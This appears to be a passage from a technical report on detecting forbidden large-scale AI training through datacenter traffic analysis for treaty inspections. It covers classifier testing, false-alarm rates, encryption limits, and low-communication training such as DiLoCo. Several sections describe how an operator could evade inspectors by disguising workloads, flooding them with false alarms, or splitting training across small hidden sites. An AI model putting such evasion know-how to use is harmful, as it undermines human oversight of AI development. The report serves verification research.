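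Measurements of leakage can mislead if only the test data is changed. When Yu and colleagues erased IP addresses only from the test data, YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points. Nearly all of that loss disappeared when they erased the addresses from the training data too, so the unfamiliar format had caused most of it. This objection doesn't apply to the drops Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured, because they retrained the models every time.

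### Tests for a treaty classifier

A classifier for treaty monitoring should pass a test for each of these problems before anyone relies on it. The table lists what testers would need to keep out of the training data.

| Test | What to keep out of the training data |
|---|---|
| Unseen models | Every trace from some model families and sizes |
| New parallelism layouts | Every trace from some ways of dividing the work, such as all runs with expert parallelism |
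| New hardware and software | One generation of accelerators, one type of network, one encryption setting |
| Another site | Every trace from one data center |
| Later dates | Everything recorded after a major software update |
| Mixed jobs | Links that carry two or more jobs at once |
| Unknown workloads | Whole categories of lawful work, for which the right answer is "unknown" |
| An operator who adapts | Disguises invented by a team that can study the classifier and try again |

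Most of the traffic experiments on AI systems described so far would not qualify. In the NVLink experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, every program in the test data was also in the training data. Pouryousef and colleagues came closest to a layout test when they changed how teams of agents communicated, and accuracy fell sharply.

Some encouraging evidence on changes in hardware comes from a detector that doesn't use network traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) classified work on nine GPU models from readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Accuracy was consistently above 90 percent when they trained on one data-center GPU and tested on another, but often below 50 percent when they trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-center one. Testers should therefore choose hardware that resembles what the operator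 will install next.

A short calibration visit might recover much of the performance that a classifier loses at a new site. Sharma and colleagues' model failed when they moved it from one dataset to the other without retraining, but five labeled connections per category were enough to recover 91 percent of the loss. In a cluster, the inspector could get such examples only for work that the operator was willing to show.

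The tests also need to be combined. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, the method that performed best under drift performed worst on several pages at once, with an average precision of 0.03. A real violation could involve a new model on new hardware next to a lawful job, and an operator would look for the combination on which the classifier performed worst. An average score across the tests would hide that weakness.

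Detectors can be tested against an operator who adapts to avoid detection. In 2026, researchers tested other workload detectors on training disguised as other work. These included Rahman and Tajdari's detector and the power-draw detector in Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

### False alarms when violations are rare

A classifier could pass all these tests and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 99 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of lawful days. Suppose also that the base rate is one violation per 10,000 pod-days, where a pod-day is one pod watched for one day. The probability that an alarm is real is then

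(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. An inspector watching 100 pods would get roughly one false alarm every day, and one real alarm every hundred days.

Juarez and colleagues criticized earlier fingerprinting studies for ignoring how often people visit the monitored pages. Their own classifier was over 90 percent accurate at telling whether a visit was to one of four monitored pages. It detected 80 percent of those visits and raised false alarms on 2.6 percent of the others. If the four pages were among 30,000 that people visited equally often, only 0.4 percent of its alarms would be real. If the four pages made up 3.5 percent of visits, about half of the alarms would be real.

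The same effect makes published precision figures misleading. Rahman and Tajdari reported a precision of 97 percent on data in which 62 percent of the runs were training runs. Their detector found 98.9 percent of the training runs and raised false alarms on 3.06 percent of the rest. At those error rates, if one run in 10,000 were a violation, about one alarm in 310 would be real.

Nobody knows how often states would break an agreement on AI, so one in 10,000 is only an illustration. If there were one violation per 100 pod-days instead, half the alarms in the first example would be real. An inspector can raise the base rate by watching only pods large enough to matter.

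### Does watching for longer help?

A large training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can wait for more alarms before deciding. If the classifier's errors are independent from one day to the next, each further alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 99. A second alarm would raise the probability from 1 percent to just under 50 percent, and a third would raise it to 99 percent.

Errors on different days are unlikely to be independent, because a lawful workload that looks like forbidden training today will probably look like it tomorrow. For example, if a rule bans only training above a certain size, a smaller, permitted run would also exchange gradients after every step. The table gives the probability that an alarm is real in three cases. In all three, the false-alarm rate is 1 percent on any single day, and any violation continues throughout.

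| Alarms on consecutive days | All false alarms are random | 1 in 100 comes from a workload that triggers the alarm daily | Half come from such workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 2% |

In the last column, watching for a month would be barely more informative than watching for two days. The 10,000 pods would include one violator and about 50 lawful pods with unusual work, and the violator and these lawful pods would all trigger the alarm every day.

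Missed violations can repeat as well, because a disguise that works for an operator one day will probably still work later that week. Even a classifier that caught a violation on only half of all days would almost certainly catch a month-long run if its errors were independent, but it could miss the whole run if the same disguise kept working.

### Why an inspector can tolerate more false alarms

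Someone spying on Tor users can't ask them what they were reading, and a false alarm may put an innocent person under suspicion. An inspector can follow up an alarm by questioning the operator, which has agreed to inspections and declared what its pods are doing. Rahman and Tajdari similarly say that, when setting the threshold, a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives to avoid missing a run, while a cloud company would not want to keep flagging its customers.

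Declarations could considerably reduce the number of alarms to follow up. Suppose they account for 95 percent of the false alarms in the original example and never lead the inspector to dismiss a real one. One in six of the remaining alarms would then be real, and an inspector with 100 pods would have to follow up an alarm about once every 17 days. Workloads that trigger the alarm daily would also be less of a problem, because the inspector could examine each of them once and add its traces to the approved set.

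This works best when follow-ups are easy and declarations are honest. If a follow-up means showing the inspector some code, even one visit will be a heavy burden for an operator doing secret military work. A dishonest operator could trigger alarms on purpose until the inspector stopped taking them seriously. It could also get an unusual lawful workload approved and later run a forbidden job with the same traffic pattern. The inspector would therefore have to recheck approved workloads at random and at short notice, so every exemption would add to its work.

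## What does large-scale training look like in flow records alone?

The classifiers described so far had to learn from labeled recordings. Large-scale training should be easier to recognize, because engineers know in advance what its traffic will look like. Much of this pattern is visible even in flow records, which give only the addresses, start time, duration and byte count of each exchange. Cloud companies already use it to find faults in jobs whose code and models belong to their customers.

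### Why training traffic has a rhythm

Groups of accelerators have to average their gradients before any can start the next training step, so the links between groups are fairly quiet for most of a step and very busy near its end. The software repeats the same exchanges in the same order, often for weeks. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in total but random from moment to moment.

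Each GPU also exchanges data with the same few others. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 512-GPU job that trains eight copies of a model, with each copy divided into eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Over the network, a GPU exchanges data with at most nine of the other 511: its seven counterparts in the other copies and up to two neighbors in its own pipeline. The paper also plots the traffic of four network cards in a job on Alibaba Cloud. The traffic came in regular bursts of up to 15 Gb/s, with little or nothing in between. These were one-second averages, and the true peaks came close to the full speed of the link. A training round on that platform typically takes about 30 seconds.

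Flow records from the scale-out network miss most GPU traffic. In one example from *UB-Mesh* (2025), tensor parallelism and a related method that splits long texts across chips produce about 97 percent of all training traffic, and much of that can stay on scale-up links. Data-parallel traffic can dominate what reaches the scale-out network. *MonkeyTree* (2026) puts data-parallel traffic at 7.5 times pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model.

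The following invented records show outgoing traffic from one GPU in server A. Server B holds the next pipeline stage, and server C holds the same layers as A in another copy of the model.

| Start | From | To | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | A | B | 34 MB | 1 ms |
| 1.6 s | A | B | 34 MB | 1 ms |
| 2.4 s | A | B | 34 MB | 1 ms |
| 5.8 s | A | C | 410 MB | 8 ms |
| 5.9 s | A | C | 520 MB | 10 ms |
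| 6.0 s | A | C | 130 MB | 3 ms |
| 7.0 s | A | B | 34 MB | 1 ms |

The last record begins a new step, and the sequence repeats every 6.2 seconds. The transfers to B are the same size because they carry activations for equal batches of tokens. The transfers to C vary in size because the software sends gradients in several pieces as it finishes different parts of the model.

### How LLMPrism reads the records

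In 2025, researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published LLMPrism, a system that reconstructs training jobs from records like these. They built it to diagnose slow jobs on a platform whose owner can't look inside them.

LLMPrism begins by grouping GPUs that exchange flows. For example, if GPU A exchanges data with B and C, all three belong to one group, along with any other GPUs that B or C exchanges data with.

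Grouping GPUs by the network traffic between them usually splits a job into several groups. Liu and colleagues explain that when GPU 1 in one server has data for GPU 2 in another, the software first passes it over NVLink to GPU 2 in its own server, which then sends it across the network. GPU 1 therefore exchanges network traffic only with GPU 1 in other servers, and a job on eight-GPU servers can look like eight separate jobs. LLMPrism uses the physical layout to merge groups that occupy the same servers, which could wrongly combine two small jobs that share a server. On Alibaba Cloud, Liu and colleagues found that 83 percent of training containers (the software packages customers run their jobs in) had eight network cards, while the rest had fewer and might have shared a server with other containers.

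LLMPrism then finds the boundaries between steps with change-point detection, a statistical method for finding abrupt shifts in a sequence's behavior. Between A and C, flows start a tenth of a second apart during a burst, then nothing happens for nearly six seconds, and this jump in the gap between flows marks a boundary.

Within each step, LLMPrism checks whether the flows between two GPUs are uniform in size. It labels a pair with uniform flows as pipeline-parallel and a pair with varying flows as data-parallel, so it would classify A and B as pipeline neighbors and A and C as counterparts in different copies. From the step boundaries and labels, it can build a timeline of when each GPU was computing and when it was communicating.

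In the published tests, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it identified the parallelism with 96 percent accuracy from one minute of flow records, and a refinement step raised this to 100 percent. Some of these mistakes are easy to catch, because if GPUs A and C are in the same data-parallel group, and C and E are too, then A and E must also be in the same group. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent, which would be about 19 milliseconds in a 6.2-second step.

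A one-minute record covers nearly ten steps of that length but only two of the 30-second rounds typical of Alibaba Cloud, so some jobs might need longer records. An inspector can watch a large run for weeks, which is long enough to collect them.

### What the results prove

LLMPrism is good evidence that flow records contain useful information about training. It worked on large production jobs without using packet contents or any code from the customers. Its output would also suit an agreement that limits only large runs, because it includes the number of GPUs in each job and how long they have worked together.

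LLMPrism is much weaker evidence that an inspector could tell training from other work. It ran on a training platform whose customers had no reason to disguise their jobs, and the paper reports no test against inference. The size rule described above labels traffic only as pipeline or data parallelism, because a third label is seldom needed on such a platform. It might therefore give chatbot traffic one of those two labels.

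Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector, which uses GPU sensor readings, on 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. They had disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else. There is no comparable collection of flow records, so we don't know how often LLMPrism's method would mistake a busy inference service for a training run.

### Would it still work on encrypted traffic?

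LLMPrism needs the physical layout and each flow's time, size, and endpoint addresses. Encryption affects each of these inputs differently.

An inspector who has toured the building and attached a tap to every server's cable already knows the physical layout without analyzing the traffic.

Timing survives every scheme except encryption in the optical equipment.

Transfer sizes are harder to recover under encryption. Without encryption, the first packet of each RDMA write gives the length of the whole write. Under IPsec or PSP, the inspector would have to add up the sizes of packets between two addresses until a pause or an unusually short packet. The inspector might count two back-to-back writes as one, and a few such errors could make a pipeline's uniform flows look varied.

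The addresses most often determine whether the method can run, because without them an inspector can't tell which GPUs are partners. The taps are on the cables between servers and their first switches unless the table lists another location.

| Encryption | Partners | Timing | Flow sizes | Would the method run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Exact | Yes |
| MACsec | Only the server on the tapped cable | Yes | Only totals for the cable | Step boundaries at most |
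| MACsec, with records from switches | Yes | Yes | Exact | Yes, if the inspector trusts the operator's switches |
| IPsec between servers | Yes | Yes | Reassembled from packets | Probably |
| IPsec tunnel between sites, tapped between gateways | No | Only for the whole tunnel | No | No |
| PSP | Yes | Yes | Reassembled; exact if the crypt offset exposes the write length | Probably |
| Ultra Ethernet | Yes | Yes | Reassembled, if the taps cover all of a server's links | Probably |
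| Optical-layer encryption, tapped on the fiber | No | No | No | No |

These answers follow from the packet formats, and no one has published a test of the method on encrypted traffic. Confidential-computing mode could complicate the method, because if data leaves through the host processor, an address may identify only a server and not a particular GPU. The coarser grouping might not matter much, since the method merges groups by server anyway.

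Under any scheme, the method misses traffic that stays on scale-up links, which could include all the traffic from a training run that fits inside one rack or pod.

### When the addresses are hidden

The table lists MACsec as a failure, but Liu and colleagues have shown a way to recover some of the missing information. Their system, SkeletonHunter, monitors more than 40,000 network cards on Alibaba Cloud. It infers which cards are likely to communicate using only each card's throughput, read once a second, and some knowledge of the job. An inspector could get the same throughput readings from taps on MACsec cables.

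SkeletonHunter relies on GPUs that do the same part of the work in different copies of a model having the same traffic rhythm. It converts each card's throughput into frequencies and groups cards with similar frequencies. It favors groups of equal size, requires that size to divide the number of cards in the job, and never groups two cards from the same server. The group size equals the number of copies, so groups of eight in the 512-GPU job would mean eight copies of 64 GPUs each. Small delays between bursts show the order of the pipeline stages, since earlier stages are busy before later ones.

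Alibaba Cloud knew which cards belonged to each job because it had assigned them. An inspector would have to take the operator's word for this, or find the cards whose traffic bursts together among thousands of others. The published accuracy is also of little help, because SkeletonHunter's 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall are for finding network failures, not for inferring the groups. Like LLMPrism, SkeletonHunter ran in a cloud dedicated to training.

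The one-second readings matter too. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster used to develop language models, had switch readings only every 60 seconds and notes that this interval smooths out short bursts. A 60-second average would cover nearly ten of the 6.2-second steps in Scher and Thiergart's example and show none of them. *SAKURAONE* also could not assign the switch totals to individual jobs. During one job's peak, a second job on six servers was adding to the same counters.

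### What inference looks like inside a cluster

Scher and Thiergart's estimate for inference includes only the text that a group of chips takes in. A large inference service also moves a lot of data between its own servers. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists these exchanges, which include all-reduce, all-to-all, transfers between pipeline stages, and the migration of cached data from one server to another. It gives no volumes. The figures below are calculated from model dimensions, not measured on a working service.

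Transfers of cached data are probably the traffic most likely to be mistaken for training. When a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token in every layer. It stores them in a KV cache so that it can use them for each new token it writes without computing them again. Many services now read prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another, so the whole cache has to cross the network before the answer can begin. *ARK* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi as a production service that works this way.

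For Llama 3.1 405B, *ARK*'s formula gives the size of the cache per token as

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes.

The first 2 stands for keys and values. The model has 126 layers, and each layer has 8 sets of keys and values. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore produces about 52 GB of keys and values (*ARK* gives 48 GB, apparently counting in binary units). The largest flows in a traditional data center are typically tens of megabytes.

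This changes Scher and Thiergart's comparison of training and inference traffic. Their figure of 85 KB/s of text for 128 GPUs is 42,500 tokens a second, at about two bytes per token. If those tokens were prompts for Llama 3.1 405B and other machines wrote the answers, the caches sent to those machines would total about 22 GB/s. The gradients in their training example total 131 GB/s, so training would produce about six times as much traffic as inference, instead of about 1.5 million times as much.

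Reusing caches could close the gap completely. *CALVO* (2026) describes services that pool the spare memory of many servers to store caches for recurring text, such as a long document that many users ask about. The GPUs load the document's cache over the network and process only the new question. Loading the cache of a 100,000-token document 2.5 times a second would match the gradient traffic with very little computation. *CALVO* predicts that such network-heavy inference will become a mainstream workload.

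The operator can keep much of this traffic out of an inspector's records by placing the machines that read prompts in the same pod as the machines that write answers. An inspector who taps only the links between pods would then see traffic much closer to Scher and Thiergart's original figure. An operator who had honest reasons to put these machines in separate pods would look far more suspicious.

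Expert parallelism may produce even more traffic. Suppose a model sends every token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and all of the experts are on other servers. Suppose also that each token is 7,168 numbers long, and that the numbers take one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Each token then causes

7,168 × (1 + 2) × 8 × 58 ≈ 10 MB

of traffic. At the 385,000 tokens a second that nacicankaya estimated for 256 GPUs, this would be about 15 GB/s per GPU, compared with about 1 GB/s per GPU for the gradients in the training example. Real services would send less, because some experts would be on the same server, and in a 72-GPU rack much of the exchange would take place over NVLink. Still, a service like this could easily exceed the gradient traffic of a training run with the same number of GPUs.

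Inference even uses all-reduce, the same collective operation that averages gradients in training. *PRESERVE* (2025) explains that when a model is too large for one server, tensor parallelism requires an all-reduce in every layer over the slower links between servers. The amount of data in each all-reduce grows with the number of prompts handled together. For Llama 3.1 405B and 64 prompts, each would combine about 2 MB from every GPU, and the GPUs would do 126 of them for each new token.

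An inspector therefore can't rely on volume or on recognizing an all-reduce. The timing, direction and partners are more useful, as the table shows.

| Traffic | Partners | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange | Same group at every step; all members send about equally | A burst every few seconds to half a minute | About 810 GB per copy of Llama 3.1 405B |
| KV cache transfer | Can change with every prompt; mostly one-way | When prompts arrive | About 0.5 MB per token |
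| Expert all-to-all in inference | Many members of one group; amounts vary with the text | Many times per token | Up to 10 MB per token in the example above |
| All-reduce in inference | Same small group; all members send about equally | Once per layer for each token | About 2 MB for 64 prompts |

Lawful inference traffic can also be regular, though. A company that runs millions of equally long documents through a model overnight has no users arriving at random, and its software might start a new batch every few seconds. The transfers would still be mostly one-way, but their timing would look more like training.

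LLMPrism's size rule could also misclassify inference traffic. KV caches vary in size with prompt length, so the rule could mistake their transfers for data parallelism. It could also mistake the all-reduces of a steady inference job for pipeline parallelism, because they are uniform in size. A version for inspectors would at least need labels for both kinds of inference traffic and a way to answer "neither."

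### Identifying the model from its training traffic

A few recent experiments with federated learning have tried to identify what kind of model is being trained. In federated learning, separate devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which combines them and sends back a new model. This resembles data-parallel training in a cluster, but is smaller and slower. Each device's traffic alternates between a burst in one direction, a quiet period of computation, and a burst in the other direction.

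Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, tried to distinguish convolutional networks from recurrent networks, which process sequences. They ran everything on one computer, trained their classifiers on 16 recordings and tested them on 23. The best classifier made no mistakes, and two others made one each (95.7 percent accuracy).

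*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with three different devices on a Wi-Fi network. The classifier's F1 score was at least 98 percent when the test contained only familiar models, and between 88 and 91 percent when it included unfamiliar ones. However, the convolutional networks were trained on images and the recurrent networks on sequences such as sensor readings, so the classifier may have partly recognized the typical size of an image model or the time a device needs to process images.

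Size alone is a poor way to tell similar models apart. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) moved the experiment to a 5G network, where an eavesdropper can't see individual packets but can read the base station's schedule of who transmits, when and how much. It also added transformers, the architecture behind language models, as a third model family. A classifier that used summary statistics, such as averages of size and timing, had an F1 score of 0.834, while one that tracked the rhythm of the rounds and how they changed over time scored 0.930.

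The team's conclusion that coarse statistics are insufficient is a little strong. Guessing among three families would be right only a third of the time, and nearly half of the improvement came from filling in transmissions that the receiver had missed, which raised the summary statistics' score to 0.877. The scores may be somewhat high in both cases, because the team divided five-minute windows at random between training and test data, and the paper describes no step to keep windows from the same session together.

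The result on unfamiliar traffic is much worse for an inspector. The team set a confidence threshold that accepted about 90 percent of familiar traffic, then tested whether it would reject unfamiliar traffic. It rejected only 11.1 percent, barely more than the roughly 10 percent of familiar traffic it was set to reject. The classifier's confidence was therefore almost useless for telling whether it had seen that kind of traffic before. An inspector who used such a classifier on a new kind of inference service could expect it to confidently label the traffic as some kind of training.

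## How far does low-communication training shrink the traffic?

Conventional training is conspicuous because every copy of the model exchanges its whole gradient after every step. In low-communication training, separate groups of accelerators work alone for many steps between exchanges and usually compress what they send. Researchers developed these methods to train models across distant data centers or over the ordinary internet, but an operator could also use them to make a forbidden run harder to notice.

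### The average traffic

Call each group of accelerators that trains its own copy of the model a worker. The average traffic per worker, in each direction, is

(parameters × bytes per value) / (steps between exchanges × seconds per step).

The parameters are the model's weights, and the worker sends one value for each. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and a step takes ten seconds. With two bytes per value and an exchange after every step, the average is

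(10¹² × 2) / (1 × 10) = 200 GB/s.

With half a byte per value and an exchange every 500 steps, it is

(10¹² × 0.5) / (500 × 10) = 0.1 GB/s.

Synchronizing less often cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, and compression cuts it by another factor of 4, for a total reduction of 2,000-fold. The remaining traffic is about the same as the 96 MB/s that nacicankaya estimated for the outside link of a 256-GPU chatbot service.

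The formula counts each value only once. In a ring of eight workers, each worker would send 1.75 times the formula's result, or 0.175 GB/s in this example. If each worker instead downloads every other worker's updates, its incoming traffic grows with the number of workers.

An average also leaves out timing. Each exchange in the second example is 500 GB, which would take 5,000 seconds at 0.1 GB/s, as long as the 500 steps take. A worker that stopped training until the exchange finished would be idle half the time. To keep idle time to 5 percent, it would need a link of about 1.9 GB/s, used for a few minutes in every round. Alternatively, the worker could keep training during the exchange and apply the result late.

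Long gaps between exchanges can also make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens over slow links. With eight workers, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 18.65 with an exchange every 100 steps, 22.67 with one every 500, and 28.17 with one every 1,000. Over the same range, the share of time workers spent computing rose from 36 to 85 percent at the slower of two link speeds. The model was small and the run was short, so the loss of quality at a trillion parameters could be quite different, but the 2,000-fold saving probably reduces quality to some degree.

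### Inner and outer steps

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google researchers published in 2023. All workers start a round with identical weights. Each then trains on its own share of the data for a set number of ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others, so their weights drift apart. At the end of the round, the workers average the changes in their weights. In the outer step, a second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, and all workers start the next round from the updated weights.

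Suppose one weight starts at 5.0, and two workers move it to 5.4 and 5.8. The average change is 0.6, so plain averaging would give 5.6. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the new value might be 5.7. Momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

Plain DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because an update has as many values as a gradient. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, lowers the peak by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. If a worker in the trillion-parameter example used 25 equal fragments, it would send 20 GB every 20 steps instead of 500 GB every 500. It would also keep training while a fragment was in transit and apply the combined version a few steps later, which reduces quality only slightly if the delay is short. Quantized versions round each value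 to fewer bits, such as the four bits assumed in the example.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all workers to proceed at the same pace, so one breakdown can stall the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removes that requirement. Its workers exchange fragments with a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer can combine a fragment when only one worker has reported, although it normally waits a little for others. A broken worker can rejoin later.

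Decoupled DiLoCo divided each model into 24 fragments and synchronized each fragment every 24 steps, so a worker sent and received one fragment at every step. A simulation estimated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, with one-second steps and the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Conventional training needed 198 Gb/s. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with four-bit values, a 236-fold reduction from conventional training. The longer interval and smaller values account for a factor of 96, and the rest presumably comes from overlapping communication with computation, since each exchange can take up to two steps.

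Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as conventionally trained ones. At 9 billion parameters, its model averaged 68.0 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 percent on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2. In a separate test at 2 billion parameters, rounding updates to four bits raised prediction error by 0.09 percent. Rounding them to two bits raised it by 32 percent, which the team considered unacceptable.

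*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post about the work (Douillard, 2026), also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers spread across the United States. It reports that the sites had 2 to 5 Gb/s between them and that training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with the conventional method. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning conventional training across sites would reserve more bandwidth first. A more useful result is that the run was about as fast as the same training with all eight workers in one data center.

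How much of this saving an inspector saw would depend on where the tap was. The synchronizer has one part for each worker, and the paper describes four-bit compression only for the exchange among those parts. A tap between the accelerators and their part of the synchronizer might therefore record two bytes per value, four times as much as a tap between sites.

### The largest models trained this way

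Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest published model trained with a DiLoCo-type method. Contributors who could join and leave freely trained its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each contributor was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs.

The contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That is 64 × 14 / 4,096, or about 0.22 bits per parameter. The paper describes this as more than 146-fold compression, which is correct if the original values are 32-bit. For 16-bit values, the compression is about 73-fold, and exchanging updates only every 30 steps brings the total reduction to nearly 2,200-fold.

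Each contributor recorded what it left out and added most of it to later updates, a technique called error feedback. This may be why two-bit values worked here but not in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, whose description doesn't include error feedback.

The table applies these settings to the trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps. It leaves out the cost of combining the updates.

| Settings | Bytes per parameter | Steps between exchanges | Average sent per worker | Reduction |
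|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2 | 1 | 200 GB/s | None |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with four-bit values | 0.5 | 24 | 2.1 GB/s | 96-fold |
| The example above | 0.5 | 500 | 0.1 GB/s | 2,000-fold |
| Covenant-72B | 0.027 | 30 | 0.09 GB/s | 2,200-fold |

One Covenant-72B update came to about 2 GB. Contributors uploaded their updates to cloud storage, and everyone downloaded the selected ones from there. With 20 contributors, each would send 2 GB per round and receive 38 GB. Flow records from a contributor's site would show it exchanging files with a storage company, but not which other sites were taking part.

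Covenant-72B was comparable to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher than Meta's model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). Two earlier models trained over the internet did far worse on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2.

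Frontier models are much further ahead in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, about 80 times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, nearly 140 times the Covenant-72B figure, and the gap between Covenant-72B and the largest runs of late 2026 is probably wider.

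Even open projects now train at a larger scale in conventional clusters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

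Training across several sites is also becoming normal for companies with nothing to hide. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. An inspector will therefore see more heavy inter-site traffic with an ordinary explanation.

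### Why a worker needs the whole model

Each inner step runs data through every layer of the model and then adjusts every weight, so a worker can do it alone only if it holds a complete copy of the model. Training also takes far more memory than storing the finished weights. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup, which covers the weights at two levels of precision, the gradient, and the optimizer's running averages.

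One trillion parameters therefore need 16 TB before counting activations. A B200 has about 199 GB of memory, so a worker would need at least 81 B200s, slightly more than a rack of 72. Covenant-72B's contributors could use eight because their model needed only about 1.2 TB. They also moved some data out of GPU memory when a phase of training didn't need it, so the minimum of 81 is somewhat flexible.

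An operator whose sites are too small for a full copy of the model can use pipeline parallelism across the slow links. Several sites then act as one worker, but they have to exchange activations in every step, so they can't wait 500 steps between transfers.

If two sites had shared a copy of Covenant-72B during training, about 6.4 GB of activations would have crossed the link between them in every step, with the same amount of gradient data coming back. The model's activations have 8,192 numbers per token, about 16 KB at two bytes each, and each worker processed 393,216 tokens per step. Over a 30-step round, the link would have carried 193 GB in each direction, nearly 100 times the 2 GB update. Compression could reduce the volume, with some loss of quality, but the traffic would again follow the timing of the training steps.

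### Could small hidden sites train a frontier model?

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart warned that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. They concluded that inspectors should track the chips themselves instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. In a May 2026 study, Rahman considered much smaller groups. The study assumes a treaty that requires registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs, the strictest limit in the proposals Rahman reviewed. In this scenario, a well-funded developer keeps every site just under that limit and connects the sites by household-grade internet at 100 Mb/s. The developer has about two years, during which the authorities search for it with satellite images, power records and inspections.

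Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training such a network could do. It starts with the arithmetic that the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the loss from long gaps between exchanges and is 0.90 to 0.98 in the runs Rahman models. The compression factor, η_comp, is 0.99 at the simulator's default of 150-fold compression, a figure based on Covenant-72B. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many workers that have drifted in different directions, and the factor for this, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last factor, η_act, applies only when sites share a copy of the model and compress their activations.

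A further correction accounts for the model's size. Small sites can hold only small models, and training a small model on a very large amount of data is less effective than training a larger one with the same compute. The quality-adjusted figure is the compute a conventional cluster would need to train an equally good model of the ideal size.

| Training compute after efficiency losses | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
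|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate for GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a California law sets one of 10²⁶, and a treaty proposal from 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴. Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed all three and produce models as capable as the current frontier. The simulator supports the first claim much better than the second. After the quality adjustment, the network that matches GPT-5's compute gets only 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for modest overtraining, because developers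 often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run. But the overtraining here is not modest, since this network would train its model on 31 times the ideal amount of data.

The estimates for larger networks also extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 workers, but the simulations involve up to 250 times as many workers. The estimates for sites that share a copy are especially uncertain. With eight sites per copy, a cautious value for η_act is 0.56. The results for 10²⁴ FLOP depend much less on extrapolation, since two sites would be enough and Covenant-72B has already reached half that compute.

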